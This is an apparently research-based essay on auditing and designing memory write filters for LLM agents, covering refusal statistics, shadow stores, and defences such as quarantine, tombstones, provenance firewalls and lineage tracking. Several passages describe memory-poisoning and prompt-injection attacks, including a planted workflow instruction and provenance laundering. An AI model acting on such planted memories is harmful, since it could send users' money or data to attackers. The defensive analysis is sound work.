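Parts of this log already exist. The recorder in *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) logs when an agent creates, updates or deletes a memory, and links each retrieved memory to the task step that used it. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a supervising agent records every proposal it declines and the rule that accepting it would have broken. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for recording an agent's reasoning, requires a recorded verdict before anything enters long-term memory. It also logs rejected claims with a suggested repair, and marks quarantined claims so that an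 agent can tell an unproven claim from one that never existed.

Such logs are still rare. Of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey, 88 dealt with auditing how an agent used its memory, and the survey calls that work shallow. It also points out that an auditor can't reconstruct a memory's provenance later if nobody recorded it at the time.

The topic label is a proposal. A separate classifier should assign it to every candidate note before the filter decides, so that refused and saved notes are labeled the same way.

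### Compare refusal rates by topic

With the topics recorded, an operator can calculate a refusal rate for each one, but small topics give very uncertain rates. If a filter has refused none of n notes, the 95% upper limit on its true refusal rate is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

With no refusals in 750 messages, as with Bhowmik's pattern filter, the upper limit on the refusal rate is about 0.4%. (The limit of 0.5% given earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.) With no refusals in 30 notes on one topic, the limit rises to about 10%. A filter could therefore refuse one medication note in ten, and an operator who had checked only 30 of them might not have seen a refusal.

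Large differences in refusal rates show up sooner. In the earlier medication example, the filter refused 10 of 50 medication notes, which gives a 95% interval of 10% to 34% for the refusal rate. If it refused 5 of the 950 other notes, the interval for those is 0.2% to 1.2%. The two intervals are far apart, even though the operator has seen only 15 refusals.

These intervals assume that the notes are independent, which they often aren't. All ten refused medication notes might come from one user who keeps mentioning the same drug. The operator should therefore also count how many users had a note refused and, if a few users account for most refusals, compare numbers of users instead of notes. An operator who tests 20 topics, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, should also expect about one topic to look unusual by luck alone. It is safer to treat the unusual topics as a shortlist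 and check them against the next month's notes.

Someone has to read some of the refused notes to tell mistaken refusals from correct ones. A high refusal rate on one topic doesn't show that the filter is making mistakes, because attackers may favour that topic. Notes about payments, for example, probably attract more attacks than notes about gardening.

### Review a random sample of refused notes

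Suppose a filter has refused 200 notes. The operator picks 10 at random, and a reviewer judges 6 of them harmless. The best estimate is that 60% of the refused notes, or 120, were false rejections. The 95% interval is wide, from about 52 to 176 notes, because the reviewer read only 10. If the reviewer had read 50 notes and found 30 harmless, the estimate would still be 120, but the interval would narrow to about 90 to 147.

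The operator can calculate the false rejection rate by dividing the number of harmless notes the filter rejected by the total number of harmless notes, rejected and saved. If the filter rejected an estimated 120 harmless notes and saved 9,800 notes, nearly all of them harmless, the rate is 120 / (9,800 + 120), or 1.2%, with a range of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

The sample of refused notes has to be random. User complaints are a poor guide because most users never learn that a note is missing. An operator can review more notes on a sensitive topic, but must weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, suppose 20 of the 200 refused notes concern medication, and the reviewer reads 10 of those and 18 of the other 180. She finds 8 harmless medication notes and 6 harmless notes on other topics. Each medication note she read represents 2 refused notes and each of the others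 represents 10, so the estimate is 8 × 2 + 6 × 10 = 76 false rejections. Without the weights, she would wrongly estimate 100, because 14 of the 28 notes she read were harmless.

In *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), people labelling candidate memories often disagreed, mostly about whether to reject a suspicious note or send it for review. An audit can avoid some of this disagreement by asking reviewers only whether the note was harmless, not what the filter should have done with it. Reviewers should also see the original message, because a short note gives them little to judge by.

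The closest example is Bhowmik's blind audit of 50 drops by a read filter, described earlier. It found that two of the drops (4%) were justified, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 13.7%. Both were among the four that the annotator had marked as unsure, so the result depended slightly on how Bhowmik settled those four.

Keeping the refused text also lets an operator test a new filter on old notes. *Memory Is a Derivation* put the same 391 candidate notes through three versions of its check on evidence. Two models had labelled the notes independently, with a blind review of disagreements, so the researchers could count the good notes lost and bad notes saved under each version. For valid notes with incomplete citations, letting the checking model see more of the conversation raised the share saved from 58.0% to 95.5% with Gemma and from 85.7% to 98.2% with Llama.

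### Submit matched harmless notes

Reviewing refused notes shows how often the filter is wrong but not always what triggers it. To find the trigger, an operator can submit pairs of harmless notes that are as alike as possible except in subject, wording or source.

| What differs | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user takes oxycodone at 8 every morning | The user takes the bus at 8 every morning |
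| Wording | Ignore Martin Hale's invoices; his account is closed | Don't pay Martin Hale's invoices; his account is closed |
| Source | Martin Hale's account is closed (from the owner) | Martin Hale's account is closed (from an email) |

Only pairs in which the filter refuses one note and accepts the other help show whether a note's subject affects the filter's decision. Suppose an operator submits 100 pairs like the one about oxycodone, and the filter treats both notes alike in 90 of them. In the other 10, it refuses only the medication note nine times and only the control note once. If the subject made no difference, either note would be equally likely to be the one refused, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 2% of the time. With only five such pairs, even a 5–0 split in either direction would happen by chance 6% of the time. An operator looking for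 a small difference may therefore need hundreds of pairs.

Some unequal treatment is intentional. An operator may want the filter to be stricter with emails than with the owner, and the test only measures how much stricter it is. Changing the subject also changes the wording, so the pairs need to cover many drugs and many harmless alternatives.

Researchers have used this method on related systems. Liu's tests of source labels and document formatting, described earlier, changed one feature of a text and kept the rest the same. *Memory Is a Derivation* built 70 groups of four examples to test whether it mattered if the evidence for a note was in one place or scattered through a conversation. It also changed the checking model's instructions without changing the note. Asking the model to confirm extra true details could make it reject more valid memories. Nobody appears to have published a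 set of pairs for comparing how write filters treat different subjects.

Test notes with known answers can also reveal a filter that refuses many notes without doing anything useful. In tests by Li and colleagues, A-MemGuard withheld true claims but no false ones on one model. A log would have shown many refusals, but not that the withheld claims were true.

### Build a shadow store

The earlier steps measure how the filter changes notes. To see how it affects the agent, an operator can feed the same inputs into a shadow store that has no filter, then give the agent the same questions and tasks with each store and compare the results.

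Bhowmik's experiment was in effect a test of this method. He kept each version's notes in separate storage and checked that every filter had judged every item exactly once. An early bug shows why the second precaution matters. When he first combined his defences, the read filter lost access to the store and failed on every question. The bug caused a crash, but he notes that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

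An operator needs more than one unfiltered store for a comparison. When Bhowmik built unfiltered stores from the same conversation more than once, they differed by up to 21 notes, and accuracy differed by up to 3.0 percentage points. So a filtered store with 15 fewer notes than its shadow might have lost nothing to the filter. To allow for this variation, he counted a question as correct only if the agent got it right in at least two of the three runs. He also compared the versions question by question, because accuracy varied enough between conversations to hide an effect of a few points.

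Checking whether each memory store can supply particular facts is a better way to compare stores than counting their notes. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Mem0's deduplication absorbed 67% of the claims admitted from agents running on Gemma and 86% of those from agents running on Llama. Two stores can therefore differ greatly in size and still contain much the same information.

Repeated unfiltered builds still underestimate the noise, because refusing any message changes the notes that the software extracts from later messages. An operator could measure this effect by building a third kind of store, though nobody seems to have tried this. In that store, the system would drop harmless messages at random, as often as the real filter refuses them. If the agent does equally badly with the random losses, the problem is losing notes in general, but if it does worse with the real filter, the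 problem is which notes the filter refuses.

The questions also need care. If a filter refuses one note in 200, few ordinary questions will touch the gap, so the operator should write some from the refused notes themselves. For each question or task, the audit can compare three things:

- **Recall.** The operator checks whether the agent gives the right fact. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares answers with and without memory and records whether memory improved each answer, made it worse, left it the same or changed it without affecting whether it was right. Sorting the answers from two stores in this way would stop gains on some questions from hiding losses on others.
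- **Abstention.** The operator checks whether the agent admits that it doesn't know. Bhowmik first scored this with a program that looked for phrases of refusal. It agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 108 answers, and all 17 errors were refusals that it had missed. An audit that relied on such a program would exaggerate how often the agent makes things up.
- **Actions.** The operator compares the agent's choice of tool and the details it enters. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) sorts errors in tool calls by cause, including evidence the agent didn't retrieve, evidence it retrieved but didn't use, and default values it wrongly changed or invented. If an agent orders a typical dose with the filtered store and the right dose with the shadow store, the filter is a likely cause.

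The store can also lose facts for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, separate such causes by asking each question under three conditions. The agent first uses its memory normally. It then gets perfect retrieval, which returns any relevant notes in the store. Finally, it gets the relevant passages from the original conversation. If accuracy is 60%, 70% and 90% under these conditions, retrieval accounts for 10 points of error, writing for 20 and the model's use of the evidence for the remaining 10. (These percentages are invented.)

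An operator could do the same with both stores. If writing accounts for 20 points of error in the filtered store and 15 in the shadow store, the filter adds about 5 points. Zhu and colleagues designed the method to study how agents deteriorate over 50 to 200 sessions, but it should also work for testing safety filters.

A shadow store contains every attack the filter would have stopped, so the agent that reads it should use only simulated tools, and no live agent should have access to it.

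### Restore a refused note

A shadow store measures the combined effect of all the refusals. To find out whether one refusal changed a decision, the operator can add the refused note to the agent's memory and run the decision again. In Martin Hale's case, she would ask the agent whether to pay his June invoice, first with its usual memory and then with the owner's remark added.

An operator can put the note directly into the agent's context to test whether the agent would have used it, or put it back into the store to test whether the agent would have both retrieved and used it. If the note changes the decision only when it is put directly into the context, retrieval was a problem as well as the filter.

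*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao et al., 2026) comes closest to testing this, using an assistant that remembers conversations containing text and images. The researchers took questions that the assistant answered correctly and made 267 of the answers wrong by introducing errors, such as deleting the necessary fact from a note or keeping the right note out of the search results. When they restored the missing or altered fact and asked again, 209 answers became right. Of the rest, 55 had changed by chance or were also wrong in a control run, and 3 stayed wrong.

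About a fifth of the wrong answers therefore had little to do with the error the researchers had introduced. The researchers could tell because they repeated the questions and ran a control that reordered the sentences in the same notes without changing any facts. An operator who restored a note and asked only once would sometimes blame the filter for a random change in the answer.

Losing a fact mattered mainly when nothing else in memory recorded it. Jiang and colleagues deleted a fact in 130 cases. In the 49 where nothing else supplied it, 61% of the answers became wrong, compared with 2% in the control. In the other 81, 9% became wrong, compared with 4% in the control. An operator with limited time should therefore start with refused notes whose facts appear nowhere else in memory.

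The same experiment offers some direct evidence that lost facts can return. By the end of the conversation, the affected notes could again supply the missing fact in 35% of these cases, presumably because the software had merged later messages into them. However, the researchers had deleted only one fact from each note. A fact may return less often when a filter blocks the whole note, because there is no note left to merge later messages into.

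Asking the agent whether its memory is complete is a poor substitute for this test. In one case, Jiang and colleagues took a note saying that a well-placed warehouse could cut delivery times by 20–40% and replaced the figure with "a significant amount". The assistant gave that phrase as its answer, judged the answer well supported and proposed no repair. The researchers' software rejected that judgment because the note didn't answer the question, and it could recover the figure only because it had the original message.

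Restoring information can also do harm. When Jiang and colleagues let the assistant check and repair its own memory without knowing which answers were wrong, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong. An audit has to count both the answers that improve and the answers that get worse.

### Could an attack detector find a missing note?

Running the agent again for every refused note would be slow, so it is worth asking whether existing tools could do some of the work. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use a similar comparison to find memories that mislead an agent. They return the agent to its state just before an action and run the rest of the task twice. In one run the agent has its retrieved memories as they are. In the other, a language model has rewritten one of them to remove anything harmful while keeping the useful facts. The researchers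 then record four yes-or-no results:

- **Action change:** the agent chose a different tool, entered different details or planned different steps.
- **Attack removal:** an attack succeeded with the original memory and failed with the rewritten one.
- **Violation removal:** the agent broke a policy with the original memory but not with the rewritten one.
- **Task recovery:** the agent failed the task with the original memory and completed it with the rewritten one.

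The researchers repeat each comparison three times and use the majority result. Because these comparisons are too slow for live use, they train a smaller model to predict the four results from what is known before the action. DriftGuard then rewrites any memory with a high predicted risk. In one test with planted commands, it reduced successful attacks from 46.68% to 5.28% and raised completed tasks from 47.71% to 77.28%.

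As built, DriftGuard can't find harm caused by a missing note, such as one a filter refused, because it examines only memories that the agent has retrieved. Three of its four results also count only improvements. If rewriting a memory makes a successful task fail, DriftGuard ignores the failure because it is designed to find harmful memories. That failure would be the most useful result for an audit of refusals, since it shows that the agent needed what was removed. *MemAudit* (2026), which looks for poisoned memories after an agent has misbehaved, also searches only for memories whose presence does harm.

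The operator could reverse the comparison by treating the run without the refused note as the original and the run with the note restored as the alternative. Task recovery would then mean that the agent failed without the note and succeeded with it, which is harm from absence. If an attack succeeded only with the note restored, refusing it was correct. This follows from how Pan and colleagues define their results, but nobody has tested it.

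DriftGuard tests only four memories at a time, while a quarantine might contain hundreds. The operator could search the quarantine with the agent's own query and test only the closest matches. DriftGuard also changes only one memory at a time, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, so it can miss effects that depend on several. If the filter refused all three notes needed to answer the ibuprofen question, restoring any one of them might change nothing. The operator should also try restoring all the refused notes on a topic together. Gao and colleagues found a similar dependence when they removed planted notes one at a time and in pairs.

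### An audit can undo the privacy protection

Most of these steps work best if the operator keeps an audit copy of refused notes. But if a filter removed a diagnosis to protect the user, the audit copy still contains it. The agent can't read that copy, but an employee or an intruder might.

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, a July 2026 note by France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its council for AI and digital technology (CIANum), shows how hard it is to satisfy both aims. It recommends that users be able to see, for every task, which personal data an agent system used, which agents and outside services took part, and what they exchanged. That requires detailed records. But the note also stresses that European law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for a limited time. It recommends a separate memory for each agent, with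 a limited size and automatic expiry.

CIANum and CNIL give the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder she shares with her agent. She can't easily check that the information is gone from every part of the agent's memory. A quarantine or a shadow store would be another place to check. CIANum and CNIL also suggest comparing different agents' memories to make sure they are consistent and up to date. The comparison might expose a gap if one agent's filter refused a fact that another agent saved, but not if both agents used the same filter.

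Some ways of logging make the conflict worse. The log in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* never removes anything, which helps auditors but is a problem for a user who wants her data erased. An operator could put only the decision and a random reference number in the permanent log, and keep the text elsewhere so that it can be deleted. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a system for tracing shared memories, stores a hash of each message between agents (a short code computed from the text) instead of the text itself. A reviewer can use hashes to confirm that two messages are identical, but can't read the messages from them. Hashes aren't completely private either, because anyone who guesses a short message, such as "The user is pregnant", can compute its hash and look for a match.

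The table compares four ways to limit the risk. The comparison is based on how each one works, because no experiment appears to have tested them against each other.

| Approach | What the operator can learn | What the operator may miss | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete refused text after a few days | How many recent refusals were mistakes | Harm that appears months later | A leak before deletion |
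| Keep the text but restrict access | Nearly everything, including later effects | Little, if reviewers have enough time | Misuse by staff, or a break-in |
| Keep topic labels without text | Which subjects the filter refuses most | Whether the refusals were mistakes | Labels that are revealing in themselves |
| Use only synthetic notes | What triggers the filter | How often real users write such notes | Almost none |

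Even topic labels can reveal a good deal about a user. For example, an entry might show that a filter refused five notes about addiction from the same user. The operator can reduce this risk by separating the labels from users' identities and reporting only totals for large groups, but then can't tell whether all the refusals came from one person.

An operator can combine synthetic notes with topic labels to estimate how many real notes a filter refused. If the filter refuses 20% of realistic synthetic notes about medication, and the log shows that users' conversations produced 50 medication notes, the filter probably refused about 10 of them. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read real notes, but its accuracy depends on how closely the synthetic notes resemble them.

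Restoring notes is harder when refused text is kept only briefly. The filter refused the owner's remark about Martin Hale in March, and a two-week quarantine would have deleted it long before the invoice arrived in June and made it relevant. A reviewer could instead write a test question while the text is still available, such as whether the firm should pay a new invoice from Hale. She could ask the agent the question with and without the note, record whether the answer changed, and let the text expire. This would catch only the uses she can foresee, though knowing what the note says would help her.

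The user may be the best reviewer for mistakes that nobody foresees, because she already knows what she told the agent. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on preventing agents from reusing outdated memories, recommends that systems show why they rejected a memory, protect private ones and give authorised users a way to recover them. If the assistant told a user that it hadn't saved a note about her medication, she could correct the mistake without any staff reading the note. But the notice would have to appear where only she could see it, because it would reveal that she takes medication.

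## Which designs lose less while still protecting the agent?

The designs that lose the least keep suspect notes but limit how the agent can use them. In tests, some stopped every planted attack while letting the agent complete nearly all its legitimate tasks. But the test conditions favored these designs, and nobody appears to have compared them with a write filter on the same ordinary notes. The designs also protect mainly against harmful actions, so a false note can still lead to a wrong answer.

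The table compares five alternatives with silent refusal. Most of it is inference from how each design works.

| Design | What it prevents | What the agent can still lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent refusal | Any later use of the note | The note and any sign of it, permanently | Almost none |
| Quarantine with review | Use of the note before someone approves it | The note, until then | Reviewers' time, and a stored copy of sensitive text |
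| Tombstone | Use of the content, and false claims that a subject never came up | The content | A record that the subject came up |
| Provenance label | Little by itself | Little | Reliable records of sources |
| Selection once the question is known | Use of the note in the wrong context | Notes wrongly ranked low for one question | A check on every search |
| Limits on what a note may authorise | Harmful actions based on the note | Time, when an action needs confirmation | More questions for the user |

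### Quarantine and the reviewer's queue

Until someone releases a quarantined note, the agent is no better off than if the filter had refused it. If a filter quarantines the owner's remark about Martin Hale in March, a reviewer who reads it within a week can restore it long before the June invoice, but one who is four months behind won't see it until after the invoice arrives.

GovMem, a policy for agents that save lessons from records of their own work, wrongly saves fewer notes than a simpler rule but sends most candidates for review. It checks whether repeated claims rest on separate evidence or one copied source, looks for evidence against them, and then saves the note, rejects it or sends it for review. On 120 candidate memories labelled by people, the simpler rule, based on source and scope, had a false promotion rate (the rate of wrongly saved notes) of 37.1%. GovMem's rate was 3.2%,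 or 11.1% on held-out examples. But it sent 69.2% of the candidates for review, and without a reviewer's help it saved only 44.8% of the notes worth saving.

At that rate, an agent that proposed 1,000 notes would leave 692 for a reviewer. Reviewing them at half a minute each would take nearly six hours, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything. The caution may still be justified for some agents. When people examined 133 high-impact candidates from coding agents, they judged none safe to save automatically, not even the 11 that had passed an automatic check.

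An operator could shorten the queue by reviewing notes only when a task calls for them. When the bookkeeper asks about Hale's invoice, the software could search the quarantine, find the owner's remark and ask him to confirm it before the agent uses it. He would see few notes and know why each one was needed. The bookkeeper would have to wait for his reply, though, and an attacker could word planted notes to match common questions. No published test of this arrangement appears to exist.

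### Telling the agent that something is missing

A tombstone can stop the agent from treating the absence of a note as evidence, though it doesn't restore the note itself. If the store contains the entry "A filter refused a note from the owner about Martin Hale on 4 March", the agent can tell the bookkeeper to ask the owner. Nobody seems to have tested tombstones for refused memories, but the idea fits the results of Min and colleagues. Their models had the most trouble recognising that a list was incomplete when the only clue was the type of source, and a tombstone is a much plainer clue than that.

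A tombstone, an entry recording that a filter refused a note, needs enough detail for a search to find it. A search about an invoice would rarely return an entry that reads only "note refused", because the two have little in common. Adding a name or topic solves that problem but reveals more. "A filter refused a note about the user's pregnancy" reveals most of the private fact, so tombstones are better suited to suspected attacks. For private facts, the system can save the note with a typed placeholder where the fact was.

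Attackers could also abuse tombstones by sending the agent hundreds of suspicious messages about a supplier. This could fill the store with warnings and make the agent doubt everything it knew about the supplier. Merging repeated tombstones into one entry with a count would limit the damage.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that adds a hash of every saved note to a log that only grows. Deleting a note adds a marker, called a tombstone, with the note's identifier and the reason for the deletion, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history. As described, the tombstone helps auditors rather than the agent. A note that a filter refuses never enters the log, so a designer would have to record refusals as well.

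### Keeping the note but limiting its authority

A provenance label is useful only if it stays attached when the memory software edits a note. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page containing the words "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup." The software might summarise this as a workflow that the user follows. The new note doesn't look like an attack, and it no longer shows that the text came from an untrustworthy source.

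Writing the source into the note's text didn't protect the agent. In one test with 30 planted notes, the agent carried out the attacker's action 26 times with ordinary summaries and 29 times with summaries that mentioned their sources. Asking a model to work out the source from the text also failed. A strict version blocked every legitimate task, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks.

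Xu and colleagues therefore built the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which stores the source in separate fields. The platform fills these in from its own records, such as the channel through which the text arrived and whether the user confirmed a request. The model that writes the note can't change them. The firewall has six levels of authority, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim based on several sources gets no more authority than the least trusted of them:

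authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its sources

The only exception is a recorded confirmation from the user for that particular action and target. Before the agent uses a tool, the firewall finds the memories that supplied the details, such as an account number, and compares their authority with the risk:

- Reading or searching requires at least an external source.
- Opening a saved workflow requires user history.
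- Sending, deleting, paying or changing a password requires the user's confirmation.

Suppose an email says that Martin Hale's account has reopened. The agent can keep a note of this and mention it, but can't use it to authorise a payment. If an honest email says that the account is closed, the agent can use that note to advise against paying, because advice needs no confirmation. A write filter that blocked everything from email would lose both notes. This example follows from the published rules, but nobody has run it.

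The table shows percentage results from three of the tests. The filters tested match words in retrieved notes, so they are read filters.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on a test website | None | 100 | 100 |
| | Content filter | 30.0 | 0 |
| | Firewall | 0 | 100 |
| Memories of 3,680 web pages | None | 100 | 100 |
| | Prompt filter | 60.9 | 98.5 |
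| | Firewall | 0 | 100 |
| 726 agent records, 20 distracting notes each | None | 100 | 100 |
| | Content filter | 51.8 | 77.3 |
| | Firewall | 0 | 99.0 |

The firewall's scores are near-perfect largely because of how the tests were designed. Every legitimate task came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, and the firewall checks for that difference. The results therefore don't show how often legitimate tasks depend on memories that nobody has confirmed.

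The researchers also varied the last test to see what happens when evidence of a confirmation is missing. The agent normally retrieved 20 memories for each task. When it retrieved only ten, it missed the confirmed note in about a fifth of the legitimate tasks, and the share it completed fell to 79.4%. When the researchers removed the source records from 20% of memories, it completed 81.4%. No attack succeeded in either case.

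When this happens, the agent can still get the information by asking the user. In all 50 simulated cases, one confirmation was enough. But a user who has to confirm things every day may stop reading the requests, and Xu and colleagues didn't test for this.

The platform's records also have to be correct. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they mislabelled 10% of risky actions as harmless reading, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. The firewall also doesn't prevent false answers, because giving an answer doesn't require authority. For example, an agent that reads a planted note can still tell the user she has 15 playlists instead of 20.

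### Following a note back to its sources

MemLineage also restricts actions, and it tracks how notes derive from one another. Each writer signs its notes with a cryptographic key, so the system can tell who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them. But a signature doesn't show what a note was based on. If the agent summarises a hostile web page, it signs the summary with its own key, so the signature is valid even though the content came from the page.

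The system therefore records which memories were in the model's context when it wrote a new note. It links each of these memories to the note, with a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the memory influenced the note. The new note gets the least trusted label among the memories whose link weights exceed a threshold. A gate blocks sensitive actions based on notes with an untrusted ancestor, but the agent can still use those notes to answer questions.

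Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage on three scripted attacks and four harmless workflows. It stopped all three attacks and allowed all four workflows, while signatures alone stopped one attack. A control that withheld all memories also stopped the attacks, but it allowed none of the workflows.

A harder test had 13 sensitive actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information. A rule that blocked every action with untrusted text in the context allowed none of them. MemLineage checked each detail separately and allowed nine, while keeping the attacker's values out of all 13. For example, if a planted note changed the recipient of a payment, MemLineage could restore the correct recipient from a trusted bill.

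These tests followed fixed scripts, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would fail with real agents. There is some evidence from live models. The model gpt-5.3-codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. In six banking tasks from AgentDojo, with an agent set up to trust its tools' output, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. The version that repairs payment details completed four of the six original tasks, compared with two without a defence.

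The links between notes and their sources can break. Suppose the model that assigns the weights gives the first link 0.9, and each further summary reduces the weight by 30%. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, the system ignores that link and treats the final note as trusted. The same thing happens if the agent saves a summary without recording its sources.

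A stricter setting closes that second gap by refusing any sensitive action based on a note with no recorded source note. But an instruction straight from the user has no source note either. By Ouyang and Hou's analysis, the stricter setting would block one of the four harmless workflows, in which the user had saved an instruction to send an email. The user would have to confirm such instructions again, even though she is the agent's most trustworthy source.

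### Choosing notes once the question is known

Some designers refuse notes about health because a diagnosis might turn up in a work email. Whether a note is out of place depends on the task, which a write filter can't know. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, built MemGate to make this decision at retrieval. It is a small neural network that compares the question with each candidate note and produces a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Multiplying the note's embedding by the mask weakens the features that don't suit the question:

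score = similarity (question, note × mask)

The agent then retrieves the notes with the highest scores. MemGate never changes the store, so a diagnosis that ranks low for a work email can still rank high for a question about medication. The table shows results for OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini. The first four rows are failure rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory with MemGate |
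|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details used in unrelated tasks | – | 27.0 | 3.5 |
| Harmful requests answered | 2.5 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| Undue agreement with the user's beliefs | 25.0 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Tool settings distorted by personal traits | 48.6 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Score on LoCoMo's questions (higher is better) | – | 38.9 | 40.8 |

MemGate nearly eliminated misplaced personal details and kept the memory at least as useful overall. It reduced undue agreement much less, and more than half of the tool calls still failed. The overall LoCoMo score also doesn't show that the score on open-domain questions fell from 22.8 to 16.9. This drop may be chance, since the open-domain score never fell by more than 0.3 points in the seven other combinations of agent and model.

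This result is more encouraging than that of Bhowmik's read filter, which made mostly unjustified drops. MemGate probably did better because it considers the question and reorders notes instead of judging each one as safe or unsafe. It also added only 0.12 seconds to a typical search. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test ordinary false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists. A planted falsehood can fit the question perfectly, so MemGate may well rank it high. The diagnosis also stays in the store, where an intruder could find it.

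### Reserving places for untrusted notes

Ranking untrusted notes lower is another way to keep them without relying on them. In Karunanidhi's tests on a store where most untrusted notes were harmless, heavy weighting raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. When the answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the same weighting hid all of them. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight can both resist the attack and keep useful untrusted notes retrievable, because copying a question's wording raises a malicious note's similarity to the question by about as much as the usual gap between relevant and irrelevant notes.

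The proposed alternative reserves places for untrusted notes instead of lowering their scores. Suppose the agent retrieves 15 notes, 12 from trusted sources and three from untrusted ones. The software ranks each group by similarity alone, so the email about Martin Hale's closed account competes only with other untrusted notes, no matter how many notes the owner has written. An attacker who plants 100 notes can fill at most three of the 15 places.

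Karunanidhi proposed this design but did not build it. The attack in that study planted three false exchanges for each question, which would be enough to fill all three places and push out the honest email. Allowing only one place per source would help, unless the attacker can pose as several sources. The model might notice the conflict if the owner's notes contain the right answer, but if that answer arrived only by email, the model would probably accept the false one.

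### Is it worse to accept a bad note?

Defenders of strict filters can reply that it is worth rejecting ten harmless notes to stop one attack, because accepting a planted note can do more harm than losing a harmless one. An attacker designs a planted note to do damage and words it so that the agent will retrieve it. The filter rejects harmless notes regardless of their importance, and many of them would never have mattered. Losing one may mean the agent has to ask the user an extra question, while accepting a planted note may lead it to send her money to a thief every month.

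Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report some supporting numbers in *MemGuard*. The system, which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, saves lessons from an agent's completed tasks and checks them for correctness, not safety. A model scores each task for signs of success, and the system keeps doubtful lessons in a provisional state that resembles quarantine.

Two of the researchers checked 800 of the model's verdicts and found 60 false acceptances and 64 false rejections. Further checks kept 38 of the 60 wrongly accepted lessons out of active use. Agents later retrieved 18 of the other 22, of which 12 influenced an action and 6 were linked to a failed task. Wang and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are more serious than false rejections.

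The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the researchers never traced the 64 false rejections. Their method couldn't trace them, since an agent can't retrieve a lesson that isn't in memory. They would have had to restore each lesson and rerun the later tasks. If just 6 of the 64 lessons would have prevented a failure, the two kinds of mistake would have done equal harm in this sample.

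Another of their experiments comes closer to a fair comparison. MemGuard normally activates a lesson if its score is at least 0.70 and the model's confidence is at least 0.60. The researchers raised or lowered both thresholds by 0.05 for two models on two sets of web tasks. Lowering the thresholds reduced the success rate by 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points, and raising them reduced it by 0.6 to 0.7.

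These differences are about as large as the normal variation between runs. The researchers had also chosen the thresholds because they worked well in earlier trials, so a change in either direction was likely to hurt performance. Even so, the results provide no evidence that false rejections are negligible. Filtering was worthwhile overall, since one model's success rate on web tasks fell from 58.4% to 52.8% without it.

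Neither experiment applies easily to a personal assistant. An agent that loses a lesson about a website can learn it again from the next task, but it can't rediscover a penicillin allergy that the user mentioned once. On the other hand, none of the bad lessons came from an attacker, who could have done far more damage. The defenders are probably right about payments and passwords, but their case is weaker for health, where a missing note can be dangerous.

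### When to refuse and when to keep a labelled copy

Refusal is the better choice when storing the text is itself dangerous. A stored password is useful to anyone who breaks in, and the agent can fetch it from a password manager when needed. Refusal is also better when the law or a contract forbids an organisation to keep certain data, because a provenance label doesn't make the copy lawful, and quarantine may not either. It makes sense for clear attacks too, such as a message telling the agent to forward all future invoices to a stranger, because most agents have no legitimate use for them. A security analyst's agent is an exception, since the analyst may want a record of exactly what the attacker wrote.

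A labelled copy is better when only a note's wording or source is suspicious, especially if the fact appears nowhere else. It is safest when a separate gate controls what the agent can do and the user can check the answer before relying on it. It also suits operators who can't review quarantined notes promptly.

An email from a user's clinic about her penicillin allergy meets these conditions. The agent should keep the note, record that it came from an email, and warn her if a new prescription conflicts with it. It should ask her before canceling the prescription.
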